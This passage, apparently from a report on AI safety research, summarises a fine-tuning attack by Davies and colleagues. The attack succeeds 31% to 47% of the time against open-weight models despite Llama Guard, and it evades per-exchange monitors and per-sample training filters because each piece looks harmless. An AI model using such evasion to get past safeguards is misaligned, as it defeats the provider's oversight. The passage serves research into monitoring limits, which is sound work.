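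Their own attack was harder to stop, succeeding 31% to 47% of the time against open-weight models even when Llama Guard could block whole answers. Monitors that check one exchange at a time have the same limit as filters that check one training example at a time. In tests by Davies and colleagues, each exchange with the tuned model looked harmless on its own, as did each training sample. To catch the attack, a provider would have to compare many exchanges from the same customer, which Davies and colleagues expect to be expensive and prone to false alarms.
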